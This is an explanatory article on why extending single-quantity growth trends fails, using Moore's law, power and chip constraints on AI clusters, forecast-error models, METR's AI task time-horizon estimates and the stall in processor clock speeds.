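# Limits of extrapolating single-quantity growth trends in computing hardware and AI

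## What is a single-quantity projection, and what ends one?

A single-quantity projection forecasts one measured quantity by extending its past growth, without accounting for the inputs to that growth. For example, a forecaster might plot the number of components on a computer chip each year, draw a line through the points and extend it. The best-known case is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then research director at the chip maker Fairchild and later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the most complex chips would go from about 60 components to about 60,000 in ten years. In *Keynote Transcript* (2003), an address to circuit designers, Moore recalled that the forecast had proved more precise than he ever imagined. His slides for the talk, *No Exponential Is Forever* (2003), include a less accurate forecast from around 1975, which used the same method to predict silicon wafers 57 inches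 across by 2000. The actual wafers measured 300 millimetres (about 12 inches).

The same man used the same method to make two forecasts about the same industry. One was a famous success and the other was a joke, though both were straight lines on the same kind of graph paper. The results differed because the two kinds of growth needed different things to continue, which neither graph showed.

### Chips, clusters and training runs

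A transistor is a switch that turns on or off with changes in voltage. The *Semiconductor Glossary* (2022) from NIST, the US standards institute, defines an integrated circuit as many transistors, from several to billions, combined into one small circuit. A chip is a piece of semiconductor carrying such a circuit, individually packaged for use in a phone or computer. Factories build many circuits side by side on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cut the wafer to separate them.

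In a training run, a developer repeatedly adjusts an AI model's internal numbers to fit a large body of example data. Language models take in this data as tokens, units of text somewhat shorter than a word on average. Researchers measure a run's total computation, called its training compute, in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers. A machine's FLOP/s is the number of these operations it performs each second. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that training compute grows about 4x a year.

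Large training runs need a cluster, meaning many AI chips wired together to work on one job. Definitions differ on borderline cases. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) counted systems on one contiguous campus that could support the training of large models and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. The leader in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts of power.

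### Exponential growth and the straight line

Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. The physicist Albert Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, drew out the property that matters most for forecasting: the time the quantity takes to double never changes. If N₀ is today's value, g the continuous growth rate and t the time in years, then

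N(t) = N₀ · e^(g·t), and the doubling time is T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g.

Bartlett estimates doubling time by dividing 70 by the yearly percentage growth. A quantity that grows 5% a year doubles in about 14 years and quadruples in about 28.

The shortcut is inaccurate at the growth rates common in AI. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading clusters grew 2.5x a year between 2019 and 2025. That is growth of 150%, and dividing 70 by 150 gives a doubling time of less than six months, but the correct figure is nine months. The continuous rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, and ln 2.5 is 0.92, well below 1.5. At 5% a year, the continuous rate and the yearly growth are nearly equal, so the shortcut works.

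Exponential growth curves upwards on an ordinary graph but forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Each tick on an ordinary axis adds the same amount, while each tick on a logarithmic axis multiplies by the same factor, as the teaching site MathBench explains in *Log transform straightens out exponential growth*. Taking logarithms of the formula above gives ln N = ln N₀ + g·t, the equation of a straight line with slope g. To make a projection, the forecaster extends the line through the data points and reads off the value for a future year.

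The hardware cost of AI clusters is one example. Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, and the cost of leading systems had been growing 1.9x a year. At that rate, the cost would reach about $204 billion (7 × 1.9^5.25) over the 5.25 years from March 2025 to June 2030. Pilz and colleagues project that, if the trends hold, the leading cluster of June 2030 will cost $200 billion, contain two million chips and need 9 gigawatts of power. They then ask whether anyone could supply the chips, money and power, a question that is not part of a single-quantity projection.

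A logarithmic chart that turns growth into a straight line also makes large changes look small. Moore remarked that the dips on his logarithmic chart of industry revenue looked mild, though Intel had to cut a third of its workforce in 1974 and again in the mid-1980s. Similarly, the last doubling before a projection's target year takes up the same space on the chart as the first, but it adds more than all the earlier growth combined, and someone has to supply the inputs for it.

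### Inputs and the crossing date

Growth in any quantity depends on inputs. A computing cluster needs electricity, money, floor space and chips, and a language model needs text. A growth projection holds only while the supply of every input keeps up.

An input can grow more slowly than the headline quantity because efficiency improves. Pilz and colleagues found that cluster performance per watt rose 1.34x a year. Dividing the 2.5x annual growth in performance by 1.34 gives growth in power demand of about 1.9x a year, close to the 2.0x they measured directly. This growth in demand for the input is the figure to compare with supply.

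Let D be present demand for an input, S its present supply, and g_D and g_S their continuous growth rates. After t years demand is D·e^(g_D·t) and supply is S·e^(g_S·t). Setting the two equal and solving for t gives

t = ln(S/D) / (g_D − g_S).

The result is the crossing date, when demand would exceed supply. An input whose supply grows at least as fast as demand has no crossing date. Among the remaining inputs, the one with the earliest crossing date is the binding constraint, even if the others are plentiful. Epoch AI took a similar approach, using 2024 figures to estimate the largest training run that power, chip manufacturing, data and communication delays would each allow by 2030. It judged that power would probably be the first constraint to bind and chip manufacturing the second.

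As a hypothetical example of the formula, suppose demand for an input equals 1% of supply today and grows 4x a year, while supply grows 1.3x a year.

| Year | Demand | Supply | Share of supply in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 | 4 | 130 | 3% |
| 2 | 16 | 169 | 9% |
| 3 | 64 | 220 | 29% |
| 4 | 256 | 286 | 90% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 371 | 276% |

Since ln 100 is 4.61 and ln 4 − ln 1.3 is 1.12, t = 4.61 / 1.12, or about 4.1 years. After two years, more than nine-tenths of the supply is still free, so anyone looking only at the current share would see no problem.

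When growth is fast, a large error in the estimated ceiling moves the crossing date only a little. If the true supply is ten times the estimate, the numerator grows by ln 10, or 2.30, and the crossing comes about 2 years later (2.30 / 1.12). If the true supply is a tenth of the estimate, the crossing comes about 2 years sooner. A forecaster whose estimate of the ceiling could be off tenfold in either direction can therefore still place the date between roughly 2 and 6 years from now.

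Bartlett gave the example of bacteria that double every minute and fill a bottle at noon. At 11:55 the bottle is 3% full. At 11:59 the bacteria gain three more bottles, which quadruples their total space, but all four bottles are full by 12:02.

The lesson depends on the gap between the two growth rates. If demand in the example grew 1.4x a year instead of 4x, the crossing would be 62 years away, and a tenfold larger supply would delay it by another 31. Errors in the growth rate also move the crossing more than errors in the ceiling do. If demand grew 3x a year, the crossing would come after 5.5 years, which is 1.4 years later than at 4x. At 4x, supply would have to be nearly five times larger to cause the same delay. A forecaster with limited time should probably focus on estimating the growth rates.

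The date marks only the end of growth at the old rate. After the crossing, the quantity in the example could still rise 1.3x a year with its supply, and faster if efficiency improved. The formula suits only inputs that arrive at a steady rate, such as electricity, or that users can share without using them up. For a stock that gets used up, such as oil, the date depends on cumulative use. Bartlett called the time until such a stock runs out its exponential expiration time, and the American Physical Society, in a notice of his collected papers, gives it as (1/k) · ln(kR/r₀ + 1), where R is the stock, r₀ the present yearly use and k the growth rate of use. A stock equal to a hundred years of present use lasts only about 30 years if use grows at 7% a year.

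### Four kinds of constraint

A physical constraint is a limit that more money can't remove while the design stays the same. Chip makers long kept power down by lowering the voltage of their circuits, but Moore pointed out that a digital device needs at least a few hundred millivolts to overcome electrical noise. Heat kept processor clock speeds far below the 30 gigahertz that some forecasts predicted.

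An economic constraint limits growth when more of the input exists, or could exist, but nobody can or will pay for it. Moore gave an extreme case. He plotted the chip industry's revenue and the world's total output on one chart, and the lines met in 2017, when the industry would have been the entire economy. He concluded that revenue growth had to slow. Factory costs impose a tighter limit. They double about every four years according to Rock's law, a rule of thumb that *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on genome data, cites alongside Moore's law. That is 19% a year, while Moore put the long-run growth of chip revenue at 14% a year. If both rates held, the share of industry revenue needed to build one new plant would double about every 16 years.

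Data can become a constraint because people write web pages for their own reasons, not to keep pace with language models. Epoch AI expected the unique text on the indexed web, about 500 trillion words, to grow by only 50% by 2030.

Finally, a constraint is deliberate when a company or government decides to stop or slow growth that the inputs would still allow. The crossing formula does not apply here, because a decision has no supply curve. Epoch AI separated its estimate of what was technically feasible from the question of whether developers would choose to invest the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

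Whether a constraint is economic or physical sometimes depends on how soon the resource is needed. Epoch AI thought that a developer willing to pay could add a great deal of generating capacity within three to five years of deciding to. Electricity is therefore an economic constraint for a developer planning that far ahead, but effectively a physical one for a developer who needs it next year.

### Why the trends last as long as they do

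Some of these trends lasted for decades, even though the arithmetic quickly runs into limits, partly because firms reinvested their revenue. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, traced the number of transistors per square millimetre on Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013 and found six waves. In each, density rose at least tenfold within about six years and then barely moved for at least three. They suggest that the pauses made economic sense because sales of established products paid for the research behind the next wave. Moore described a similar habit in recessions, when firms kept spending on new chips because prices of old ones never recovered enough to restore profits. The products also helped, since more powerful computers let engineers design more complicated chips.

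Moore's law also depended on coordination, because Intel relied on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment and could not shrink transistors alone. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, Moore and his closest associates promoted the law for this reason and set up industry roadmaps, which are published tables of technical targets for future years. The National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) records that hundreds of scientists and engineers from industry, universities and government worked on the American roadmap. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy. Because the trend was partly planned, its good fit to past data is evidence that many firms kept to the plan, which they do for as long as they can afford it.

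The remaining reason is a long run of separate inventions. *The real cost of sequencing* describes such trends as many overlaid S-shaped curves, each representing a technique that improves quickly and then levels off. Burg and Ausubel tentatively link their waves to particular advances, including a new type of transistor in 1964 and the printing of circuits with deep-ultraviolet lasers in the 1990s. Nothing guarantees that the next technique will arrive on time, but people close to the work have also been too quick to assume that it would not. Moore once thought that chip features would stop shrinking at about one micron, a couple of wavelengths of visible light, and later that a quarter of a micron might be the limit. By 2003 factories were mass-producing chips with 90-nanometre (0.09-micron) technology.

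## What can the past curve tell us on its own?

Growth slows as it nears a limit, but the slowdown is usually too small to see while a forecaster could still use the warning. The growth curve may therefore be no better a warning than Moore's guesses about the smallest chip features.

### Why early data hide the ceiling

The standard model of growth towards a limit is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. If x is the quantity, K the ceiling and g the initial growth rate, then the growth rate at any moment is g · (1 − x/K). A quantity near zero grows at almost the full rate g, a quantity at half the ceiling grows at half that rate, and growth stops at K. The curve with this property is

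x(t) = K / (1 + A·e^(−g·t)), with A = (K − x₀)/x₀,

where x₀ is the value at time zero.

Early on, the term A·e^(−g·t) is far larger than 1, so the 1 in the denominator makes almost no difference. Dropping it gives the matching exponential, E(t) = (K/A)·e^(g·t), which is the line a forecaster would draw through the early points on a logarithmic chart. Dividing the logistic by this exponential gives

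x/E = A·e^(−g·t) / (1 + A·e^(−g·t)) = 1 − 1/(1 + A·e^(−g·t)) = 1 − x/K.

The percentage gap between the two curves therefore equals the percentage of the ceiling already reached. The table compares today's gap with the error from extending the exponential for five more doubling times.

| Share of ceiling reached today | Gap below the exponential today | Forecast divided by outcome, five doubling times later |
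|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.3 |
| 5% | 5% | 2.7 |
| 10% | 10% | 4.6 |
| 25% | 25% | 11.7 |
| 50% | 50% | 33 |

A 10% gap is hard to detect because real data scatter by more than that. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the yearly costs of dozens of technologies. For transistors, the yearly change in the logarithm of cost typically differed from its average by 0.24, or roughly a quarter. The 10% gap takes years to build up and is still less than half of one typical year's deviation.

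Fitting a logistic curve to the data doesn't solve the problem, because the estimated ceiling depends largely on noise. If the true ceiling were ten times higher and early growth were the same, the quantity would now be only about 10% higher. The forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate g and the starting value from the same points, and a slightly lower g would offset much of that difference.

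The bend in the curve is obvious once the quantity has passed half its ceiling, but by then the growth rate has already halved. Even an accurate estimate of the ceiling may apply only to the current technique. Chip density, for example, rose through a series of S-curves.

### How well extrapolation has worked

Simple extrapolation has a better record than this suggests. Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik (2013) tested several forecasting rules on 62 technologies, including a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law (1936), in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law came close behind, according to the abstract as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). The square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly with the length of the forecast,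 so doubling the length roughly quadrupled that error.

Moore's law and Wright's law perform alike because they usually predict the same thing. Under Wright's law, cost is a·Q^(−w), where Q is cumulative production. If Q grows as e^(h·t), cost falls as e^(−w·h·t), which is Moore's law. Their predictions differ only when the growth rate of production changes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two laws' errors and found that they had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases. Wright's law uses a variable other than time, but past data contain few cases where that made much difference.

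Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how far off such forecasts are likely to be. The usual way to project a trend is to fit a straight line to the logarithms, which treats each year's deviation as temporary. They used a random walk with drift instead. If y is the logarithm of cost, then

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + shock,

where the drift μ is the average yearly change and the shock is random. Shocks are permanent in this model. After an unusually good year, the forecast starts from the new, lower cost and adds μ for each year ahead. The forecaster estimates μ by averaging the last m yearly changes. That average equals the last value minus the first, divided by m, so only the two end points of the window affect it.

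The forecast can go wrong for two reasons. Future shocks add up: if one year's shock has variance σ², then τ independent shocks have variance τσ². The estimate of μ is also imperfect, because it averages only m noisy changes, and its variance is σ²/m. Projecting τ years ahead multiplies that mistake by τ and its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

error variance = σ² · (τ + τ²/m).

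Error in the estimated drift contributes more to the forecast error than future shocks do only when the forecast covers more years than the record it is based on. A 20-year forecast from five past changes has a variance of 100σ², so its typical error is ten times a typical yearly shock. With 16 past changes, the typical error falls to 6.7 times a yearly shock.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with hindcasts, tests in which a method forecasts past years using only data from before them. They took 53 technologies, gave the method six years of data at a time, and made every possible forecast up to 20 years ahead, a total of 6,391. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good years tended to follow good years, while the formula treats each year's shock as independent. Adding one parameter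 for this tendency brought the predicted errors close to the observed ones at nearly every horizon. However, they chose the parameter's value, 0.63, to match those errors, and averaging direct estimates from the price series gave only 0.25. The width of the corrected error band is therefore partly an empirical fit.

Transistors show why a forecast with such large errors can still be useful. Their cost fell by about 39% a year, or 22,000-fold over 20 years. With only six years of data and the squared error doubled, the typical error is about 30-fold. That is far too inaccurate for predicting prices in the next decade, but a planner can still learn from the forecast that the change will be enormous.

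The uncertainty matters more for solar panels, where the trend is slower. Farmer and Lafond projected from a 2013 price of $0.82 per watt and an annual decline of about 10%. Their central forecast for 2030 is roughly $0.15, but the range within two standard deviations runs from about $0.02 to nearly $1.20. They put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. A wide range with a tested error rate is probably still better than unaided judgement. They point out that expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

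### What the error band leaves out

The formula holds only if μ stays constant. It allows for unlucky years but not for a break in the average rate of progress itself. Farmer and Lafond acknowledged several such breaks in their data. They did not model them, but judged them neither large nor common enough to ruin the forecasts. The breaks did add to the hindcast errors, so the corrected band allows for about as many breaks as their technologies had on average. It does not widen when engineers know that a particular technology is approaching a limit.

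That average may also be too favourable for computing and AI. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement over the whole record was not statistically significant, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster partway through the record would not have known which ones to drop. Of the 53 that remained, 39 were chemicals and four were hardware. The chemical data came from a 1972 book, so they end before the 1973 oil shock. All 53 series measure unit costs, which can keep falling without using more of any resource, whereas growth in a cluster's power demand requires more electricity.

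The hindcasts also contain a hint of slowing. The errors showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Few of the series were long enough to test forecasts that far ahead.

Faster trends were also noisier. The typical yearly shock was about three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, and in DNA sequencing it was almost equal to that rate. The largest forecast errors therefore occur for the technologies that improve fastest.

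A forecaster could instead look for a break by comparing average growth before and after a suspected date. With m₁ yearly changes before it and m₂ after, the standard error of the difference is σ·√(1/m₁ + 1/m₂), and statisticians commonly require a difference of about two standard errors. If the rate of decline in transistor costs had halved at the end of Farmer and Lafond's record, which holds 37 yearly changes, their figures imply that the test would take about four more years to detect it. For solar panels, whose trend is weak relative to its noise, the test would never detect a halving, because with only 33 past changes, twice the standard error of the old trend (0.052) already exceeds the change to be found (0.05).

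Both calculations assume independent shocks. If good and bad years came in runs, detecting a break would take even longer. A forecaster who picks the suspected date after looking at the chart will also find too many breaks.

### How the choice of window changes the forecast

The end points of the window determine the drift, so the choice of starting year can change a forecast more than anything else in the calculation. The trend in AI time horizons is an extreme example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks and rates each task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives METR's running estimates, mainly for software tasks.

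In January 2026, METR (2026) published revised estimates from an enlarged set of 228 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes. METR also fitted the growth of the longest horizons over three time windows. The last column of the table extends each fit for two years, starting from 320 minutes.

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon in November 2027 |
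|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 13-fold | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 48-fold | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 302-fold | 1,600 hours |

At 40 hours a week, these three forecasts range from less than two weeks of work to about 40 weeks, though all use the same organisation's data and method. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 ran from 107 to 161 days, which gives forecasts of 124 to 603 hours. The forecasts from the other two windows fall outside that range because the interval covers uncertainty within one window but not the choice of window.

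The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. METR's task revision alone shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, enough to nearly triple a two-year projection. The trend line became steeper because estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

Farmer and Lafond found that longer windows gave better forecasts on average, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest window that most of their data allowed them to test. On that evidence, a forecaster would favour the 196.5-day figure. A forecaster who uses a short window adapts faster when the rate of progress has changed, but also treats a lucky run as a new trend. The choice depends on whether something changed in 2023 or 2024, and the horizons alone aren't enough to tell.

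The same problem arose in a dispute over progress at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to assess whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration.

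A break can also be a single jump rather than a steeper slope. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, matched the points quite well. The difference matters for forecasting because a jump adds to the trend only once, while a steeper slope keeps adding to it. This was an informal refit of a small number of points, but outsiders can't do much better because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

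### When the instrument reaches its limit

Every two-year forecast of time horizons also exceeds what METR could measure at the time. METR says estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The trend would pass 16 hours in April 2026 if time horizons doubled every 88.6 days, and in early October if they doubled every 196.5 days. By May 2026, METR could say only that the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

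The limit exists because METR needs enough tasks that a model fails; without them, the data don't constrain the upper end of its estimate. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that of the previous leader two months earlier, but Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact.

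Small decisions in the analysis also matter more near the limit. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. The correction barely changed the fitted trend. A copy of METR's results from August, charted in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

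On 20 November 2026, METR extended its scale with a new task set that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

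This allows a rough check of the January fits. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September 2026, a little over nine months after Opus 4.5. Extended to that date, the slowest fit gives about 14 hours, the middle one 24 and the fastest 49. A working week of 40 hours is closest to the fastest fit, which a preference for long windows would have ruled out. The check is weak because the figure is second-hand and comes from a different set of tasks, and METR's earlier change of tasks moved individual estimates by more than half.

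Open-ended work remains harder to place on the scale. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model that can do programming that takes a person a week may therefore still fail at other work that takes just as long.

Data from inside AI companies show how much the time horizon depends on the tasks measured. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The 50% horizon for that work was thus probably under four hours, less than a tenth of a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times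 those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. Some of the gap comes from how task length is measured, since METR's times reflect generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field could be as much as ten times faster.

Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than extrapolated. OpenAI's figures only partly support this. In March its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. At that modest success rate, the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. The slower growth Naam describes appears at 80% success, where the agents can still handle only tasks of a few minutes.

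## Why did processor clock speeds stop rising when forecasts said 30 gigahertz?

A processor works in steps timed by an electrical clock signal, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps a second, or 1,000 megahertz (MHz). Clock speeds rose about fiftyfold during the 1990s, then stalled at just under 4 GHz in 2004. The people who forecast further increases had much more information than the past trend. Some of them designed the chips and had already calculated how much heat a continued trend would produce.

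### How shrinking kept chips cool

A logic gate is a small group of transistors that computes one simple function of its inputs. Since the mid-1980s most processors have used a type of circuit called CMOS, in which a gate draws almost no power except while its output is changing. Each change moves charge on or off the gate's wiring, and the energy this takes grows with the square of the voltage. The power a chip spends on switching, called its dynamic power, is

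P = a · C · V² · f,

where a is the share of the circuits that switch in an average step, C their total capacitance (the charge they hold per volt), V the supply voltage and f the clock speed. Doubling the clock speed doubles the power, and doubling the voltage quadruples it. All of this power turns into heat.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out that when engineers shrink a transistor and its voltage by the same factor, power per unit of chip area stays constant. This rule is now called Dennard scaling. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives the usual factor as 1.4, so each length falls to about 0.7 of its previous value with every manufacturing generation. *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (Borkar, 1999) compares scaling the voltage this way with keeping it constant.

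| After one generation | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance of a circuit | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Supply voltage | 0.7 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Power of the circuit | 0.49 | 1 |
| Area of the circuit | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2 |

If the voltage stays fixed, the shrunken circuit uses the same power in half the area, so power density doubles with each generation and would be 32 times higher after five.

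The industry didn't follow either column exactly. According to ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), a chapter of the chip makers' international roadmap, voltage had typically fallen by only 15% per generation, while clock speeds had doubled. Putting those figures into the formula gives 0.7 × 0.85² × 2 / 0.49, or about 2.1. Heat per unit of area would therefore about double each generation, even though the voltage was still falling. Borkar found that real circuits had slightly less capacitance per square millimetre than the theory implied, which lowers the figure to about 1.9. He also noted that chips with 0.6-micron features had already passed the power density of a kitchen hot plate.

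### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage controlling it reaches a level called the threshold. Gates switch quickly only if the supply voltage is well above the threshold, so an engineer who lowers the supply voltage has to lower the threshold as well. But a transistor below its threshold still passes a small current, called leakage, which depends exponentially on the threshold voltage V_T:

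leakage is proportional to 10^(−V_T/S).

Lowering the threshold voltage by S multiplies the leakage by ten. Borkar put S at 80 millivolts for a chip at 30°C and 100 millivolts at 100°C. S depends on the heat energy of the electrons, so it doesn't shrink with the transistor. In an ordinary transistor, it can't go below about 60 millivolts at room temperature.

Borkar assumed that the threshold voltage would start at 450 millivolts and fall 15% per generation. Each generation, leakage current per micron of transistor width would then rise about fivefold and the total transistor width on a chip would grow by about 50%, so total leakage current would rise 7.5-fold. Because the supply voltage would also fall, leakage power would rise only about fivefold, while switching power would stay constant. If leakage power started at 1% of switching power, it would exceed switching power after three generations.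 Leakage also increases with temperature, so a hot chip would need even more cooling.

Each cut in voltage thus saved dynamic power but added leakage power, until further cuts were no longer worth making and supply voltages settled near one volt. Dennard's group had pointed out in 1974 that this leakage would not shrink with the transistor. In 1995, Dennard and two colleagues published scaling guidelines up to 2004 and judged that leakage would not be much of a problem until then. They did not forecast a stall after 2004, but they had identified the mechanism behind it.

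Engineers did solve a different leakage problem, in which electrons tunneled through the insulating layer inside each transistor as that layer became extremely thin. Work on replacement materials started in the mid-1990s, and Intel sold its first chips with a new insulator in 2007. An observer in 2000 could see both problems coming but would have struggled to tell which one had a solution.

The remaining limit was cooling. The National Research Council estimated that air cooling can handle at most about 130 watts per processor, and even that takes a massive heat sink and its own fan. Better cooling existed, but few desktop buyers would have paid for it, so the constraint was partly economic.

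Borkar calculated that if past trends continued, processor power would rise from 100 watts in 1999 to about 2,000 watts in 2010, or to about 10,000 watts if the voltage stopped falling. The lower figure implies a continuous growth rate of ln 20 / 11, or 0.27 a year. At that rate, power would pass a fixed ceiling of 130 watts after ln 1.3 / 0.27, or about one year, in 2000. Clock speeds rose until November 2004, when Intel released a 3.8 GHz Pentium 4, a month after cancelling a 4 GHz version. This rough estimate is therefore about four years early, partly because 100 watts was well above what most processors used in 1999. A cooler that could remove ten times as much heat would have delayed the crossing by about eight and a half years, to a date still before 2010.

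### Two Intel forecasts, wrong in opposite directions

In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Gelsinger (2001) reviewed a forecast that he and colleagues at Intel had made in 1989 by extending 20 years of data to 2000. He then made a new forecast for 2010. The table compares both forecasts with Intel's leading desktop chips, the Pentium 4 in 2000 and the Core i7-980X in 2010.

| | Forecast | Chip on sale |
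|---|---|---|
| Transistors, 2000 | 50 million | 42 million |
| Clock speed, 2000 | over 250 MHz | 1,500 MHz |
| Transistors, 2010 | 1 billion | 1.17 billion |
| Clock speed, 2010 | 20 to 30 GHz | 3.33 GHz |

Both forecasts were within about 20% of the actual transistor counts. The first forecast's clock speed was too low by a factor of six, and the second's was too high by a factor of six to nine. Even IBM's 2010 mainframe processor, which had far more elaborate cooling, ran at only 5.2 GHz.

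Part of the 1989 error probably arose because the 20-year record ended in a period of slow growth. According to Gelsinger, clock speeds had levelled off in the mid-1980s and picked up again only after the industry moved to CMOS circuits. He attributed the fiftyfold rise in the 1990s to better manufacturing, which contributed a factor of about 13, and redesigned processors, which contributed a factor of 4.

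After such a large underestimate, it was natural to be bolder the next time, but Gelsinger still allowed for a slowdown. Repeating the recent fiftyfold rise would have taken the 1.5 GHz Pentium 4 to 75 GHz, while he forecast a rise of 13-fold to 20-fold. The actual increase over the decade was only about 2.2-fold.

The same paper contains the case against the forecast. Gelsinger calculated how much power future processors would use if transistor counts and clock speeds kept doubling every two years while voltage fell only slightly. He found the results "prohibitively large for any practical application" and concluded that "business as usual" would not work. According to The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips*, he said in the talk that if designs didn't change, chips would match the heat of a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and that of the sun's surface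 five years later. He added that he didn't think anyone knew how to cool a 5,000-watt chip.

Gelsinger then proposed special-purpose circuits, several processors on one chip, processors that switch between tasks while waiting for data, and larger on-chip memories. Each of these gets more work out of a chip at a given clock speed, but doesn't make a 20 GHz clock easier to cool. No step in the paper therefore leads from the power calculation to the closing forecast.

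Perhaps he was counting on an invention that nobody had yet made. Power had started to become a problem before, in the early 1980s, and the switch to CMOS then cut the power needed for a computation more than thirtyfold, by the National Research Council's estimate. But this time no successor to CMOS was in sight, as Jan Rabaey's textbook *Digital Integrated Circuits* pointed out in its 1995 edition and again in 2003. People outside Intel also saw the problem. Isaac, a vice-president at IBM Research, called power the limiting metric in a September 2001 talk (Isaac, 2001).

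A 20 GHz processor would also have spent much of its time waiting for data. Gelsinger pointed out that the time needed to fetch data from main memory had barely changed while clock speeds rose fiftyfold, so one fetch now took as long as executing hundreds of instructions. A clock speed forecast therefore overstated the gain in useful speed, even if clock speeds rose as predicted.

### The roadmap's frequency tables

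The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) was the chip industry's joint roadmap, with more than 800 contributors to the 2001 edition. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), by the chair of the roadmap's chip design group, presents that edition's clock speed forecasts. They rise from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 11.5 GHz in 2010, 19.3 GHz in 2013 and 28.8 GHz in 2016.

Kahng's group extrapolated clock speeds after splitting the historical doubling per generation into two factors of about 1.4. One factor came from faster transistors and the other from pipelining, in which designers divide the work into smaller pieces so that each clock step passes through fewer gates. A step took as long as 32 standard gate delays in one generation of chips and 26 in the next. The group thought that about 16 was the practical minimum, because a processor has to finish certain basic operations, such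 as an addition, within one step. Going from 32 to 16 would let pipelining double clock speeds one last time, enough to sustain the old growth rate for about two generations. After that, clock speeds could rise only as fast as transistors improved.

ITRS was right that the doubling had to stop, and its three reasons were good, but they left out power, the constraint that mattered most. All three were about how much work fits into a clock step. A page later in the same chapter, ITRS warned that processors built by existing methods would exceed the power limits of their packaging more than twentyfold by the end of the roadmap.

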